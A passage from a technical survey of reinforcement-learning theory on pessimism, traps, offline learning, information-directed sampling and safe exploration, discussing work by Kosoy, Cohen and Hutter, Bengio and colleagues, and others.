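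A pessimistic agent can get stuck on a worthless arm, as arms A and B show. Suppose A's six payouts were luck and A never pays again. As the agent keeps pulling A, A's lower bound drops from −0.10 to about −0.28 and then climbs towards zero. B's lower bound starts at −1.08, because the agent has tried B only twice, and slowly falls. A's bound always stays higher, so the agent pulls A forever.

### What pessimism protects

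In exchange, a sufficiently pessimistic agent can avoid disasters that nobody described to it in advance. Cohen and Hutter prove this for agents in general environments, which may contain traps. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as an explosion. Consider a twin of the true environment that behaves in the same way until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The proof runs as follows:

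1. Until E happens, the twin and the true environment predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.
2. The posterior probability of the true environment is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior probability. The same therefore holds for the twin.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the set of hypotheses that the agent considers.
4. Any plan that would bring about E on the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers any plan with a better worst case. If there is none, it leaves the choice to a mentor.

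The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is one in 100,000, the designer needs β = 0.9999999 to lower this limit to 1 per cent. The designer doesn't need to know what E is, but the set of hypotheses must include both the true environment and the twin. No computer could run the agent with the rich sets of hypotheses that Cohen and Hutter have in mind.

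Leike's dogmatic prior used the same kind of twins to paralyse a Bayes-optimal agent, but it had to give them nearly all of the prior probability. A pessimist acts as though a twin were true even when it has only a small share of that probability.

The theorem applies to good and bad events alike. An agent that avoids causing a laboratory's first explosion will also avoid making its first discovery, if the twin for the discovery is about as probable as the twin for the explosion. Cohen and Hutter accept this and describe the purpose of pessimism as discouraging novelty.

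Pessimism can be limited to harm, leaving the agent otherwise free to pursue reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) derive bounds for a guardrail that blocks actions whose probability of harm might be too high. In one version, the guardrail considers each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all more probable ones. It then takes the highest probability of harm under any of these theories as its estimate. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01, the guarantee holds for any α below 0.0005.

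Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the episode, if a reward exceeds a threshold. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. It rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. They list how to limit this overcaution as an open question.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

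Pessimism's failure to gather evidence is not a defect when the agent has no way to gather any. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must choose a policy from a fixed dataset without further trials, so it cannot resolve its remaining uncertainty by giving up reward. For example, a hospital may want to derive a treatment policy from years of patient records without experimenting on anyone.

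Choosing the action with the best record goes wrong when some records are short. Suppose 10,000 patients received a standard treatment that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and another 20 patients each received a different experimental treatment that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. At least one of the 20 almost certainly recovered, so at least one experimental treatment has a perfect record, and the agent chooses it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the luck that inflates a treatment's estimated success rate also leads the agent to choose it. An online agent would discover the mistake over the next few patients, but an offline agent gets no more data to correct its choice before the hospital adopts the treatment.

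To make all 21 bounds hold with 99 per cent confidence, a pessimistic algorithm subtracts about 0.02 from the standard treatment's estimated value and about 2 from that of each experimental treatment. It then chooses the standard treatment. By the inequality above, it would lose at most 0.04 whenever the standard treatment is the best.

Jin and colleagues extend this to MDPs with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. For episodes of H steps, it works backwards from the last step:

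1. For each state and action, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ that is very likely to be at least as large as the error in that estimate.
3. If the result is outside the range of possible values, move it to the nearest end of the range.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of the state when planning the step before.

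With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most

2 · Σ E*[Γ(s,a)],

where the sum runs over the H steps, and E* is the expectation over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The loss therefore depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path, and gaps elsewhere do no harm. Records of good driving are enough to learn to drive well, even if they contain no crashes. But if the best policy goes where the data do not, the guarantee says little. With a dataset that contains only safe steps at the lever, the agent leaves the lever alone, and the guarantee is empty if the lever is good.

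Jin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. They conclude that pessimism is minimax-optimal there, meaning its worst-case loss is as low as possible, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

Xiao and colleagues dispute what such results establish. They study bandit rules that add κ/√n to each arm's average reward, where n is the number of times the arm appears in the data. κ is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a greedy agent. They prove that, for fixed counts, all these rules are minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided κ isn't too large in either direction. The worst-case loss is of order 1/√n, where n is now the count for the arm with the least data. That arm may be much better or much worse than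 it looks, so each rule chooses wrongly in some environment.

They also show that no rule comes close to the best possible result in each environment, so pessimism cannot be defended on that ground. Any rule that performs well in one environment loses far more than necessary in another.

Pessimism does well if the data include many trials of at least one good arm, whereas optimism does well if the data cover all the bad arms thoroughly and neglect the good ones, since an untried arm is then a good bet. Xiao and colleagues argue that the second situation is rarer. Suppose that five of ten arms, picked at random, have plenty of data and the others have a single trial each. The upper bound on regret is then lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible choices of five. With only two arms, the guaranteed share is one half. These figures compare bounds, not actual regret,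 but in simulations the share of cases in which pessimism did best also approached 1 as the number of arms grew. Doctors mostly prescribe what they expect to work, which should favour pessimism further in hospital data.

Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion that singles out pessimism. It divides the regret in each environment by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value from the data. By this measure the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the optimistic and greedy rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. But the measure is strictest when the data cover the best arm well, which is where pessimism already does well. The case for pessimism offline thus depends on the assumption that whoever collected the data had already tried something good.

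*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with a Bayesian approach and formally proves that this has an advantage in some cases. One reason to expect such cases is that an agent with memory can keep learning while people use it, which can reduce the uncertainty left by the dataset. A policy that treats that uncertainty as permanent gives up reward unnecessarily. This argument is weaker in a hospital, where the agent would be learning from patients.

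### The trap bandit experiment

The worst-case rule is also part of infra-Bayesianism, a broader theory of learning that Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced in 2020. In this theory, an agent averages over the uncertainty to which it can reasonably assign probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The main motivation is that the real world is too complex to appear on any agent's list of hypotheses, so an agent that relies on a posterior over that list may become confident in a wrong hypothesis.

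Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, an unknown mechanism sets new success rates at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. It does so even if arm 1 keeps succeeding more often, because past rates don't help predict the next one. As in offline learning, pessimism doesn't deprive the agent of useful evidence. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted rates would also choose arm 2.

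Their trap bandit provides a harder test because the agent can learn something. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small probability of giving −1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whether the world is safe or risky, but uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives the reward more often. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assign a probability to the risky world and either choose greedily or use Thompson sampling.

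| Worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Worst-case | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% risky | Worst-case | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
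| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 |

The figures fit runs of 100 steps and a catastrophe probability of 0.01 per pull. Each pull of the trapped arm then has an expected regret of 9.6, so the worst-case agent typically pulls it once, finds that it gives a reward more often, and then avoids it. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling it, because it can learn that the world is risky only from a catastrophe. Over 100 pulls, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent, close to the observed rate of 65 per cent. In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent takes the worse arm about 99 times in 100, losing 0.4 each time.

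With a correct prior, the greedy Bayesian does exactly as well as the worst-case agent in risky worlds. In this experiment, pessimism therefore helps only by protecting against a bad prior, and the prior has to be quite bad. An agent that assigns probability q to the risky world expects 0.7 − 10q from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better-paying arm if q is above 0.04. A designer who suspected even a 5 per cent chance of a risky world, and put that into the prior, would have got a cautious Bayesian agent.

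This is a proof of concept, accepted at a workshop, with two arms and no states. It shows that someone can build such an agent, and it measures what the agent gains and gives up in one case chosen to make the difference large. It does not test infra-Bayesianism's main motivation, because the true world is always among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses and only the probabilities are wrong. The trapped arm is also not strictly a trap, because after a catastrophe the agent still has both arms and can earn as much per step as before, although at 0.3 per step it would need more than 3,000 steps to make up the loss.

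The worst-case agent also succeeded because Aryal and colleagues chose what it would assume the worst about. They let it learn in the ordinary way which arm gives a reward more often, which takes a few pulls, and had it assume the worst only about what it could not learn without a catastrophe. If it had assumed the worst about everything, either arm might have been the trapped one at the start, and the two would have looked equally bad. Kosoy's rule would divide the uncertainty in much the same way, but an agent following it would have to work out the division itself.

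## What makes uncertainty cheap or expensive to resolve

Aryal and colleagues decided in advance what their agent would be pessimistic about. An agent that follows Kosoy's rule has to decide this for itself, and her comment does not define "cheap" or "expensive". One could measure how long the agent needs to recover from a test, how much reward it loses before it has the answer, or how much it loses per unit of information. One could also ask only whether a safe way of finding out exists. A useful definition should count an ordinary bandit arm as cheap and the original lever, when it is probably bad, as expensive. It should also give sensible answers in harder cases:

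- A sign next to the lever shows truthfully whether the lever is good.
- An action that is certainly not the best reveals which other action is.
- A mistake takes 10,000 steps to undo.
- A test is harmless with probability 99.9 per cent, and otherwise leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever.

### Time to recover

A test might count as cheap if the agent can soon return to the state it was in. The diameter applies this idea to a whole MDP, but the idea also applies to a single action. The agent returns immediately after pulling a bandit arm but never returns after pulling a bad lever.

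The agent can't go back after pulling a good lever either, but it has no reason to. It needs to be able to regain its expected future reward, even if it can't return to an earlier state. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) partly accounts for this by replacing the diameter with the bias span, the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states when the agent acts optimally. It also defines a one-way diameter, which counts only the steps needed to reach the most valuable state, and an agent with a good lever is one step from that state.

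Recovery time, the number of steps an agent needs to undo a mistake, is a poor measure of how much reward it loses while resolving uncertainty. An agent that spends 10,000 steps undoing a mistake loses 10 in total if it receives 0.499 per step instead of 0.5, but 5,000 if it receives nothing. On a combination lock with 10,000 settings, an agent can undo each wrong attempt in one step but needs about 5,000 attempts on average. In a bandit, every recovery takes one step, so recovery time cannot distinguish an informative arm from a useless one. A test that ends in ruin 0.1 per cent of the time has an infinite average recovery time, just like a test that always ends in ruin.

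*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) uses a time limit instead. It compares the agent with the best it could do using what it can learn within h steps, so the agent is not penalized for uncertainty that would take longer to resolve. This gives the agent a reason to leave some uncertainty unresolved, but the time limit does not restrict how much damage the agent can do within those steps.

### Total loss until the question is settled

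A better measure is the total reward the agent loses while finding the answer. Bandit theorists have defined this exactly. Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020) describe the lowest regret achievable over a long horizon as the solution to an optimisation problem that Graves and Lai formulated in 1997. In this problem, the agent divides its pulls among the arms to lose as little reward as possible while still gathering enough information to infer which arm is best.

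The way to get that information while losing the least reward may be an action that no optimistic algorithm would take. Russo and Van Roy (2014) give an example in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. In a version with 100 arms, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. An extra action gives 1/(2k), where k is the number of the winning arm. Its reward is at most 0.5, so it is never the best action, but trying it once reveals k. That loses about 0.97 in reward on average, compared with 49.5 for trying the arms one by one. Optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling never take the extra action, because they choose only actions that might be best.

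In a less artificial example, from Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, optimists do take the informative action but stop too early. Each arm has two known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The true weights are 1 and 0, and the arms have these features:

- Arm 1 has features (1, 0) and pays 1 on average.
- Arm 2 has features (0, 1) and pays 0.
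- Arm 3 has features (1 − ε, 2ε), with a small ε, and pays 1 − ε.

Arm 3 would be better than arm 1 if the second weight were above 0.5. The agent can rule this out by pulling arm 3, which loses only ε per pull but provides very little information about the second weight, or by pulling arm 2, which loses 1 per pull but measures that weight directly. If ε = 0.01 and the rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, the agent loses about 8 ln N over a long run of N steps if it relies on arm 2, and about 200 ln N if it relies on arm 3.

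An optimistic algorithm pulls arm 2 only while that arm might still have a mean reward above 1. Ruling that out takes about a quarter as many pulls as showing that the second weight is below 0.5. The algorithm must then get the rest of its information from arm 3, for a total loss of roughly 150 ln N. The ratio of this loss to the best possible loss grows without limit as ε shrinks. Lattimore and Szepesvári conclude that no algorithm that relies on optimism or Thompson sampling can be optimal in such problems. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations of this example in which an optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling both did much worse than algorithms that account for how informative each arm is.

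The measure of how much reward an agent must lose to resolve its uncertainty should therefore be the minimum over all plans that would settle the question, including plans an optimist would never consider. In environments with traps, it must also include losses that continue after the agent has its answer. Pulling the original lever settles everything in one step, and by then the agent has lost at most 0.5 in reward. Counting only that loss would make the lever seem like one of the tests that lose the least reward.

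The remedy is to count an action's entire loss at the moment the agent takes it. This loss is the difference V*(s) − Q*(s,a) from the section on traps. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) proves that the expected sum of these losses over all steps equals the expected amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. The loss required to resolve a question is then the smallest expected sum under any plan that answers it with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer has to choose δ because a noisy source such as the gauge never gives complete certainty.

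By this measure, testing an unknown lever lowers long-run value by (1 − p)/2, which is 0.495 at p = 0.01 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. Reading the sign lowers it by at most one step's reward, or 1 − γ. If a bad pull leaves the agent with no reward for 10,000 steps and then 0.5 per step again, the loss is almost 0.5 at γ = 0.999, about 0.32 at γ = 0.9999, and 0.005 at γ = 0.999999.

The test with a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin has an expected loss of less than 0.001. If it reveals whether the lever is good, then at p = 0.5 it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.749, so a Bayes-optimal agent takes it. A strict pessimist refuses it because the worst outcome is losing everything. Kosoy's wording does not make clear whether she means the expected loss or the worst-case loss. The loss from reading the sign matters less as the agent becomes more patient, but the chance of ruin does not,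 and it accumulates if the agent runs many such tests.

### Loss per unit of information

Russo and Van Roy compare the loss with what the agent learns from it. In their method, information-directed sampling (IDS), the agent chooses the probabilities π of its actions at each step so as to minimise the information ratio

Δ(π)² / g(π).

Here Δ(π) is the expected regret of the step, and g(π) is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, measured as entropy. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely answers and about 6.6 bits for a hundred. In the example with 100 arms, the revealing action provides all 6.6 bits for a regret of 0.97, so its ratio is about 0.14. Trying an arm provides 0.08 bits for a regret of 0.99, so its ratio is about 12. IDS takes the revealing action first and then always pulls the winning arm.

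A low ratio at every step guarantees low total regret. The regret of a step is the square root of the product of its ratio and its information gain. The gains cannot add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty H, so expected regret over T steps is at most √(Ψ·H·T), where Ψ is the average ratio. The agent can always keep the ratio at or below half the number of arms, or at or below ½ if every action reveals the results of all the others. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) derives a related bound without squaring the regret in the ratio, in which discounted regret is at most the highest loss per unit of information times the initial uncertainty.

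These bounds assume that an action's results follow the same distribution at every step, which excludes traps. At the lever, the safe action provides no information and may forgo a better reward, so the ratio for an agent that never pulls has a positive numerator and a zero denominator. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) sets such a ratio to infinity, so IDS always gives pulling the lever a positive probability. If Δ counts only the current step's regret, that probability is 0.0102 per step at p = 0.01, almost exactly the same as under Thompson sampling.

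Lasting damage makes a large difference here. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* puts V* − Q* in the numerator of the ratio. At a discount factor of γ = 0.999, an agent that minimises this version of the ratio pulls the lever with a probability of only about 0.00001 per step. Its Bayesian regret is 0.0099, compared with 0.451 for Thompson sampling with a new draw on every step and 0.005 for never pulling. In general, as γ approaches 1, its regret approaches p(1 − p), which is at most twice the Bayes-optimal agent's. But it still pulls eventually with probability 1, because minimising the ratio never leads the agent to leave a question unresolved.

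The same work also counts the information gained over several steps. If the sign is ten steps away, the first nine steps reveal nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would see no reason to walk there.

An agent can leave some questions unresolved if it assigns a fixed value to each bit of information. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that maximises its expected reward plus λ times the information it expects to gain. *C-IDS* (2026) shows that maximising such a sum is closely related to minimising the loss per unit of information. At the lever with p = 0.01, a pull lowers expected value by 0.49 and provides 0.08 bits, so the agent pulls only if λ is above about 6 per bit. At p = 0.49, a pull lowers expected value by only 0.01 and provides almost a full bit, so the agent pulls if λ is slightly above 0.01.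 Hao and Lattimore prove regret bounds only for environments that return to the initial state after each episode, where a mistake in one episode cannot damage the starting state of the next.

Assigning a value λ to each unit of information makes sense only if the information is about something useful. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer its whole range, which is always the best choice because the customer then picks her favourite. An agent that values information about the customer's full ranking may hide her favourites to learn what she likes second and third best. With 1,000 products, it does so if λ is above about 0.07 (with information in natural units, each about 1.44 bits). IDS avoids this because it counts only information about which action is best. Hao and Lattimore limit the problem by having the agent learn a simplified environment that still identifies a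 nearly optimal policy.

Even information about the best action varies in value. If two arms have mean rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 and the agent does not know which is better, finding out provides one bit and raises expected reward by 0.0005 per step. Learning the truth about the lever at p = 0.5 also provides one bit, but raises expected reward by 0.25 per step. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* lets the designer set a less demanding target, such as the first action whose reward is within ε of the best. In the earlier example with a reliable reward of 0.995 and 100 hidden arms, a tolerance of 0.005 makes the reliable arm the target, so the agent already knows its target and has no need to explore.

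### Whether a safe way of finding out exists

Kosoy's expanding safety envelope suggests a definition of "cheap" that doesn't require calculating a cost. A question is cheap if the agent can settle it using only actions it knows to be safe, meaning actions that lose nothing in the limit where the agent is perfectly patient. The sign makes the question about the lever cheap, though the lever is as dangerous as before. A question that the agent can settle by pulling an inferior bandit arm is also cheap, since pulling the arm does no lasting damage.

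The definition is too lenient about time, because it counts the mistake that takes 10,000 steps to undo as safe, however short the agent's horizon. It is also too strict about probability, because it rules out the test with a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin and would rule out one with a chance of one in a billion. Under a prior with many hypotheses, hardly any action is certain to be safe, so almost every question would count as expensive to resolve. A designer can add a time limit and a tolerance for small risks, but choosing them means deciding how much reward an answer is worth.

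The example of the sign also shows a problem with the word "optimism" in Kosoy's rule. The sign makes the uncertainty about the lever easy to resolve, so the rule, read literally, calls for optimism about the lever. But an optimist would pull the lever without reading the sign, just as it ignored the gauge. The rule makes sense here only if the agent reads the sign first, so its optimism has to apply to investigating rather than to the lever.

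### Quasi-traps and the worst mistake

Kosoy also objects that most existing regret bounds depend on a parameter for how harmful a mistake can be, such as the diameter or the bias span. The single worst mistake determines that parameter, and therefore the whole guarantee. Suppose that a robot can get between any two rooms of a building within 10 steps, but needs 10,000 steps to climb out of the cellar. The cellar, a quasi-trap, raises the diameter from about 10 to about 10,000 and multiplies UCRL2's regret bound by a thousand, even if the robot would fall in only once and lose at most 10,000 in reward. Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound also grows with the diameter, though more slowly. It shows that some environment with this diameter is hard to learn, but not that this building is.

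She suggests treating quasi-traps with the same caution as traps by exploring first where mistakes are quick to undo. She expects this to yield qualitatively stronger bounds and faster learning from less data. Such bounds would also imply learning within a single episode, which she considers notoriously absent in systems like AlphaStar. The guarantee would then depend on the frequency of irreversible and nearly irreversible departures from the optimal path. For the robot, one might hope for a bound of the usual form with a diameter of 10, plus 10,000 times the expected number of falls. The bound would also have to include any reward the robot misses by staying out of the cellar.

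No published theorem appears to establish a bound of this kind, though some results come close. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) studies a queue in which some lengths are extremely hard to reach. The diameter grows at least in proportion to S^(S−2), where S is the number of states. For S = 10, S^(S−2) is 100 million. A slightly modified UCRL2 still has a regret bound that, over a long run, depends on neither the diameter nor the number of states. But the proof relies on the special structure of the queue, which makes the agent rarely visit the remote states, rather than on any caution by the agent.

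Replacing the diameter with the bias span helps less than it first seemed. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports a mistake in the proof for REGAL.D, a variant of the REGAL algorithm, and conjectures that methods that rely on the bias span might not be able to learn when the diameter is infinite. Kosoy's objection also applies to the span, since the cellar can raise the span as much as it raises the diameter.

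Kosoy has proved a bound for deterministic MDPs without traps that makes the problem less severe. The bound depends on how quickly the best achievable value changes with γ, which is roughly the total reward lost in a quasi-trap. It uses the worst state under each hypothesis but averages over hypotheses. A cellar that loses the agent 10,000 in reward under a hypothesis with probability 0.01 therefore adds only about 100 to the average. If the cellar is certain to exist, averaging does not reduce its contribution.

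### Learnable and unlearnable information

Kosoy has also proposed a formal way to separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot. It uses the fact, seen earlier with Thompson sampling, that one can divide the same uncertainty into hypotheses in different ways. Let μ̄ be the average environment, whose predictions are the prior-weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. The Bayes-optimal agent's regret is

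Σ ζ(μ) · V*(μ) − V*(μ̄).

The second term and the Bayes-optimal policy depend only on the average environment, but the first term depends on how one divides that average into hypotheses. A prior may therefore be unlearnable under one division and learnable under another.

Suppose the agent has a lever with p = 0.01 and two safe actions, X and Y. One pays 0.5 and the other 0.3, and X and Y are equally likely to be the better one. The obvious division has four hypotheses, one for each combination of a good or bad lever with X or Y as the better safe action. An agent that knew the truth would get 1 with probability 0.01 and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.505 on average. A patient Bayes-optimal agent finds the better safe action, never pulls the lever, and gets almost 0.5. Its regret stays near 0.005 however patient it becomes.

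We can instead divide the same uncertainty into two hypotheses, "X is better" and "Y is better". In each, a hidden mechanism makes the lever good with probability 0.01. The average environment is the same as before, but under both hypotheses the best policy is now to take the better safe action forever, for a value of 0.5. The agent's regret goes to zero as it becomes more patient, because it can learn which safe action is better and the lever's state is now part of the environment's randomness. If a sign revealed the lever's state, the agent could learn that too, and the original four hypotheses would be learnable.

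Kosoy expects that there will typically be many learnable divisions. There is always a trivial one, in which the average environment is the only hypothesis and regret is exactly zero because nothing remains to be learned. A useful division therefore has to keep as much as possible in the hypotheses while remaining learnable.

This proposal draws an exact boundary between cheap and expensive uncertainty in the limit of patience, but it doesn't make the agent pessimistic when uncertainty is expensive to resolve. An agent that treats the lever's outcome as random judges the lever by its expected reward, so at p = 0.9 it pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent also pulls, but a pessimist would not.

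### Exact versions of the rule

These definitions turn Kosoy's sentence into at least four different rules:

1. **A budget.** Fix γ and an amount c. If the cost of resolving a question is at most c, carry out the cheapest plan that answers it. Otherwise, act as if the least favourable answer were true.
2. **The limit of patience.** Do the same, but count a question as cheap if its cost of resolution goes to zero as γ approaches 1.
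3. **A price.** At each step, choose the action that maximises expected long-run reward plus λ times the information it provides about which action is best.
4. **A split prior.** Keep the learnable information as hypotheses and treat the rest as chance. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior, follow the best policy for it for a while, and repeat.

These rules lead to different decisions even in simple cases. For an untested lever with p = 0.9, the cost of resolution is 0.05, so an agent with a budget of 0.01 never pulls it. An agent that uses the limit of patience never pulls it either, but agents that use a price or a split prior pull it immediately. The budget of 0.01 does allow the test with a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, while the limit of patience rules it out because its cost never goes to zero. However, the limit of patience would allow an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps to risk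 a mistake that takes 10,000 steps to undo.

A budget also doesn't account for the value of the answer. An agent with c = 0.01 would give up as much as 0.01 in reward to learn which of two arms yields 0.501 instead of 0.500, although knowing this gains it at most 0.0005. Setting c for each question according to the value of its answer would correct this, but the agent would then have to do much of the calculation the rule was meant to avoid.

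The split prior has a similar difficulty. Once the lever's state is a hidden part of the environment, the best policy for each hypothesis must account for any test that could reveal that state. Planning for a single hypothesis can then be as hard as finding the Bayes-optimal policy for the original prior. An agent that uses a budget avoids some of this work, because it applies a fixed pessimistic assumption to every question it cannot settle within its budget. For each of the other questions, it still needs to find the plan that uses the least of the budget, and to know how much that plan might use before trying it.

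## Algorithms that explore inside what is known to be safe

An agent that takes only actions it already knows to be harmless does not have to estimate how much it could lose by testing an action. In Kosoy's expanding safety envelope, the agent keeps to such actions and adds others as evidence shows them to be safe. Robotics researchers have built similar algorithms, because a robot that breaks during training stops learning.

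### Kosoy's expanding safety envelope

The agent in Kosoy's scheme has a list of hypotheses, each a complete MDP. She attaches to each hypothesis a set F of state-action pairs, and calls a prior with these attachments "decorated". F must satisfy two conditions:

1. Every action in F is safe if the hypothesis is true. An agent that takes it once, and acts as well as possible from then on, loses nothing in the limit of perfect patience.
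2. In every state, F includes at least one action that is optimal for all values of γ close enough to 1.

A designer can put every safe action into F or leave some out. The agent's safe set consists of the pairs that belong to F under every hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. In each state, choose at random among the actions in the safe set.
2. Continue until the agent keeps circulating among the same states, and learn where the safe actions lead from there.
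3. Discard every hypothesis that conflicts with what the agent has learned.
4. Recompute the safe set. It can only grow, because fewer hypotheses now have to agree.

The scheme fails if the agent reaches a state with no action in the safe set. Kosoy writes that the agent then "explodes". This happens immediately in Heaven or Hell, where each hypothesis allows only one of the two actions and they allow different ones.

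Suppose instead that the agent stands in a hall with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the other leads to a room that gives 0, and neither room has an exit. A sign around the corner, one step each way, shows which door leads to the better room. Every step outside the two rooms gives a reward of 0.5.

| Action in the hall | If the left door is good | If the right door is good | In the safe set at first |
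|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | safe | safe | yes |
| Read the sign | safe | safe | yes |
| Open the left door | safe | trap | no |
| Open the right door | trap | safe | no |

Waiting counts as safe because one wait only delays the better reward by one step. The agent waits or reads with equal probability, so on average it reads the sign on its second step and is back in the hall after its third. If the sign shows "left", the agent discards the hypothesis that the right door is good. Opening the left door is safe under the remaining hypothesis, so the agent adds it to the safe set and now knows the optimal policy. By then it has lost about 1.5 in total reward, which lowers its value by about 0.0015 at γ = 0.999.

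Without the sign, the safe set contains only waiting. Both hypotheses predict the same results for waiting, so the agent never discards either and the set never grows. Each wait is safe by Kosoy's definition, but the agent waits forever and loses half the available reward, a regret of 0.5 at every γ.

The same thing happens at the original lever, even if p = 0.99, because the safe set, like a strict pessimist's choice, doesn't depend on probabilities. Unlike a strict pessimist, the agent reads the gauge if there is one, because the loss from a reading shrinks to zero as the agent's patience increases. In Kosoy's sketch, the agent learns exactly how often the gauge shows "good", but a real agent would have to stop after a finite number of readings and accept some chance of error.

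### Feasibility and open questions

Kosoy claims that one can check, in time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses, whether this loop will find enough safe actions to yield an optimal policy. This is easier than checking whether a prior is learnable by any method, because the agent has no plans to compare.

The agent acts at random within a fixed set, so one can calculate, for each hypothesis, the groups of states in which the agent might end up circulating. These groups do not overlap, so there cannot be more groups than states. Kosoy argues that later rounds of the loop need not produce more.

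Exploring at random can be extremely slow. Suppose the sign stands at the end of a path with 20 forks, and a wrong turn at any fork takes the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs about two million turns on average to reach the sign. The delay is negligible for a sufficiently patient agent, but no robot would last that long.

Kosoy left open what regret bounds hold for the decorated priors on which the loop succeeds, and whether one can find, for an arbitrary decorated prior, the most probable set of hypotheses on which the loop succeeds. An answer to the second question would help because one far-fetched hypothesis can keep a useful action out of the safe set forever, and the agent might do better to ignore that hypothesis.

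Ignoring hypotheses brings back the risk that the safe set was meant to exclude. In the hall without a sign, suppose the left door is good with probability 0.7. The most probable set on which the loop succeeds contains only that hypothesis, so the agent opens the left door. Its expected reward is 0.7 per step, which is better than 0.5 for waiting. But if waiting gave 0.8, the agent would still select that hypothesis and open the left door, even though waiting would be better. To choose well, the agent would have to weigh each hypothesis's probability against what it could lose by ignoring that hypothesis.

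She speculated that finding the best set may be intractable, while finding a nearly best one may not be. She linked this to the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about which optimisation problems have efficient approximations. She also wanted an agent to keep avoiding further traps after discovering that it had ignored the wrong hypothesis. All of this comes from a forum comment that sketches an argument for feasibility in a few sentences and contains no regret bound or experiment.

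### Staying where return is possible

Most of the guarantees that researchers on safe exploration inherited assumed that an environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) lists absorbing states, which the agent cannot leave, among the features that break this property, and notes that work on safe learning often involves such "fatal states".

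Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. A policy is δ-safe if, under the agent's belief about its environment, an agent recalled at a random moment can still get back to its home state with probability at least δ. Among δ-safe policies, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for exploring, so it is optimistic wherever it can still return.

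The agent must be able to rely on a single return policy without knowing which hypothesis is true. Suppose there are two ways home and rocks block one of them, but the agent does not know which. A way home exists, but the agent might choose the blocked one. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions cannot capture this kind of safety, because an action may be acceptable once but ruinous if repeated.

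Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter test that is fast to compute. It replaces the uncertain environment with the average of the agent's hypotheses and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition. The resulting estimate of the chance of return is never too high, though it can be much too low. In one small example, the agent had a 20 per cent chance of getting stuck, but the test's estimate was 40 per cent.

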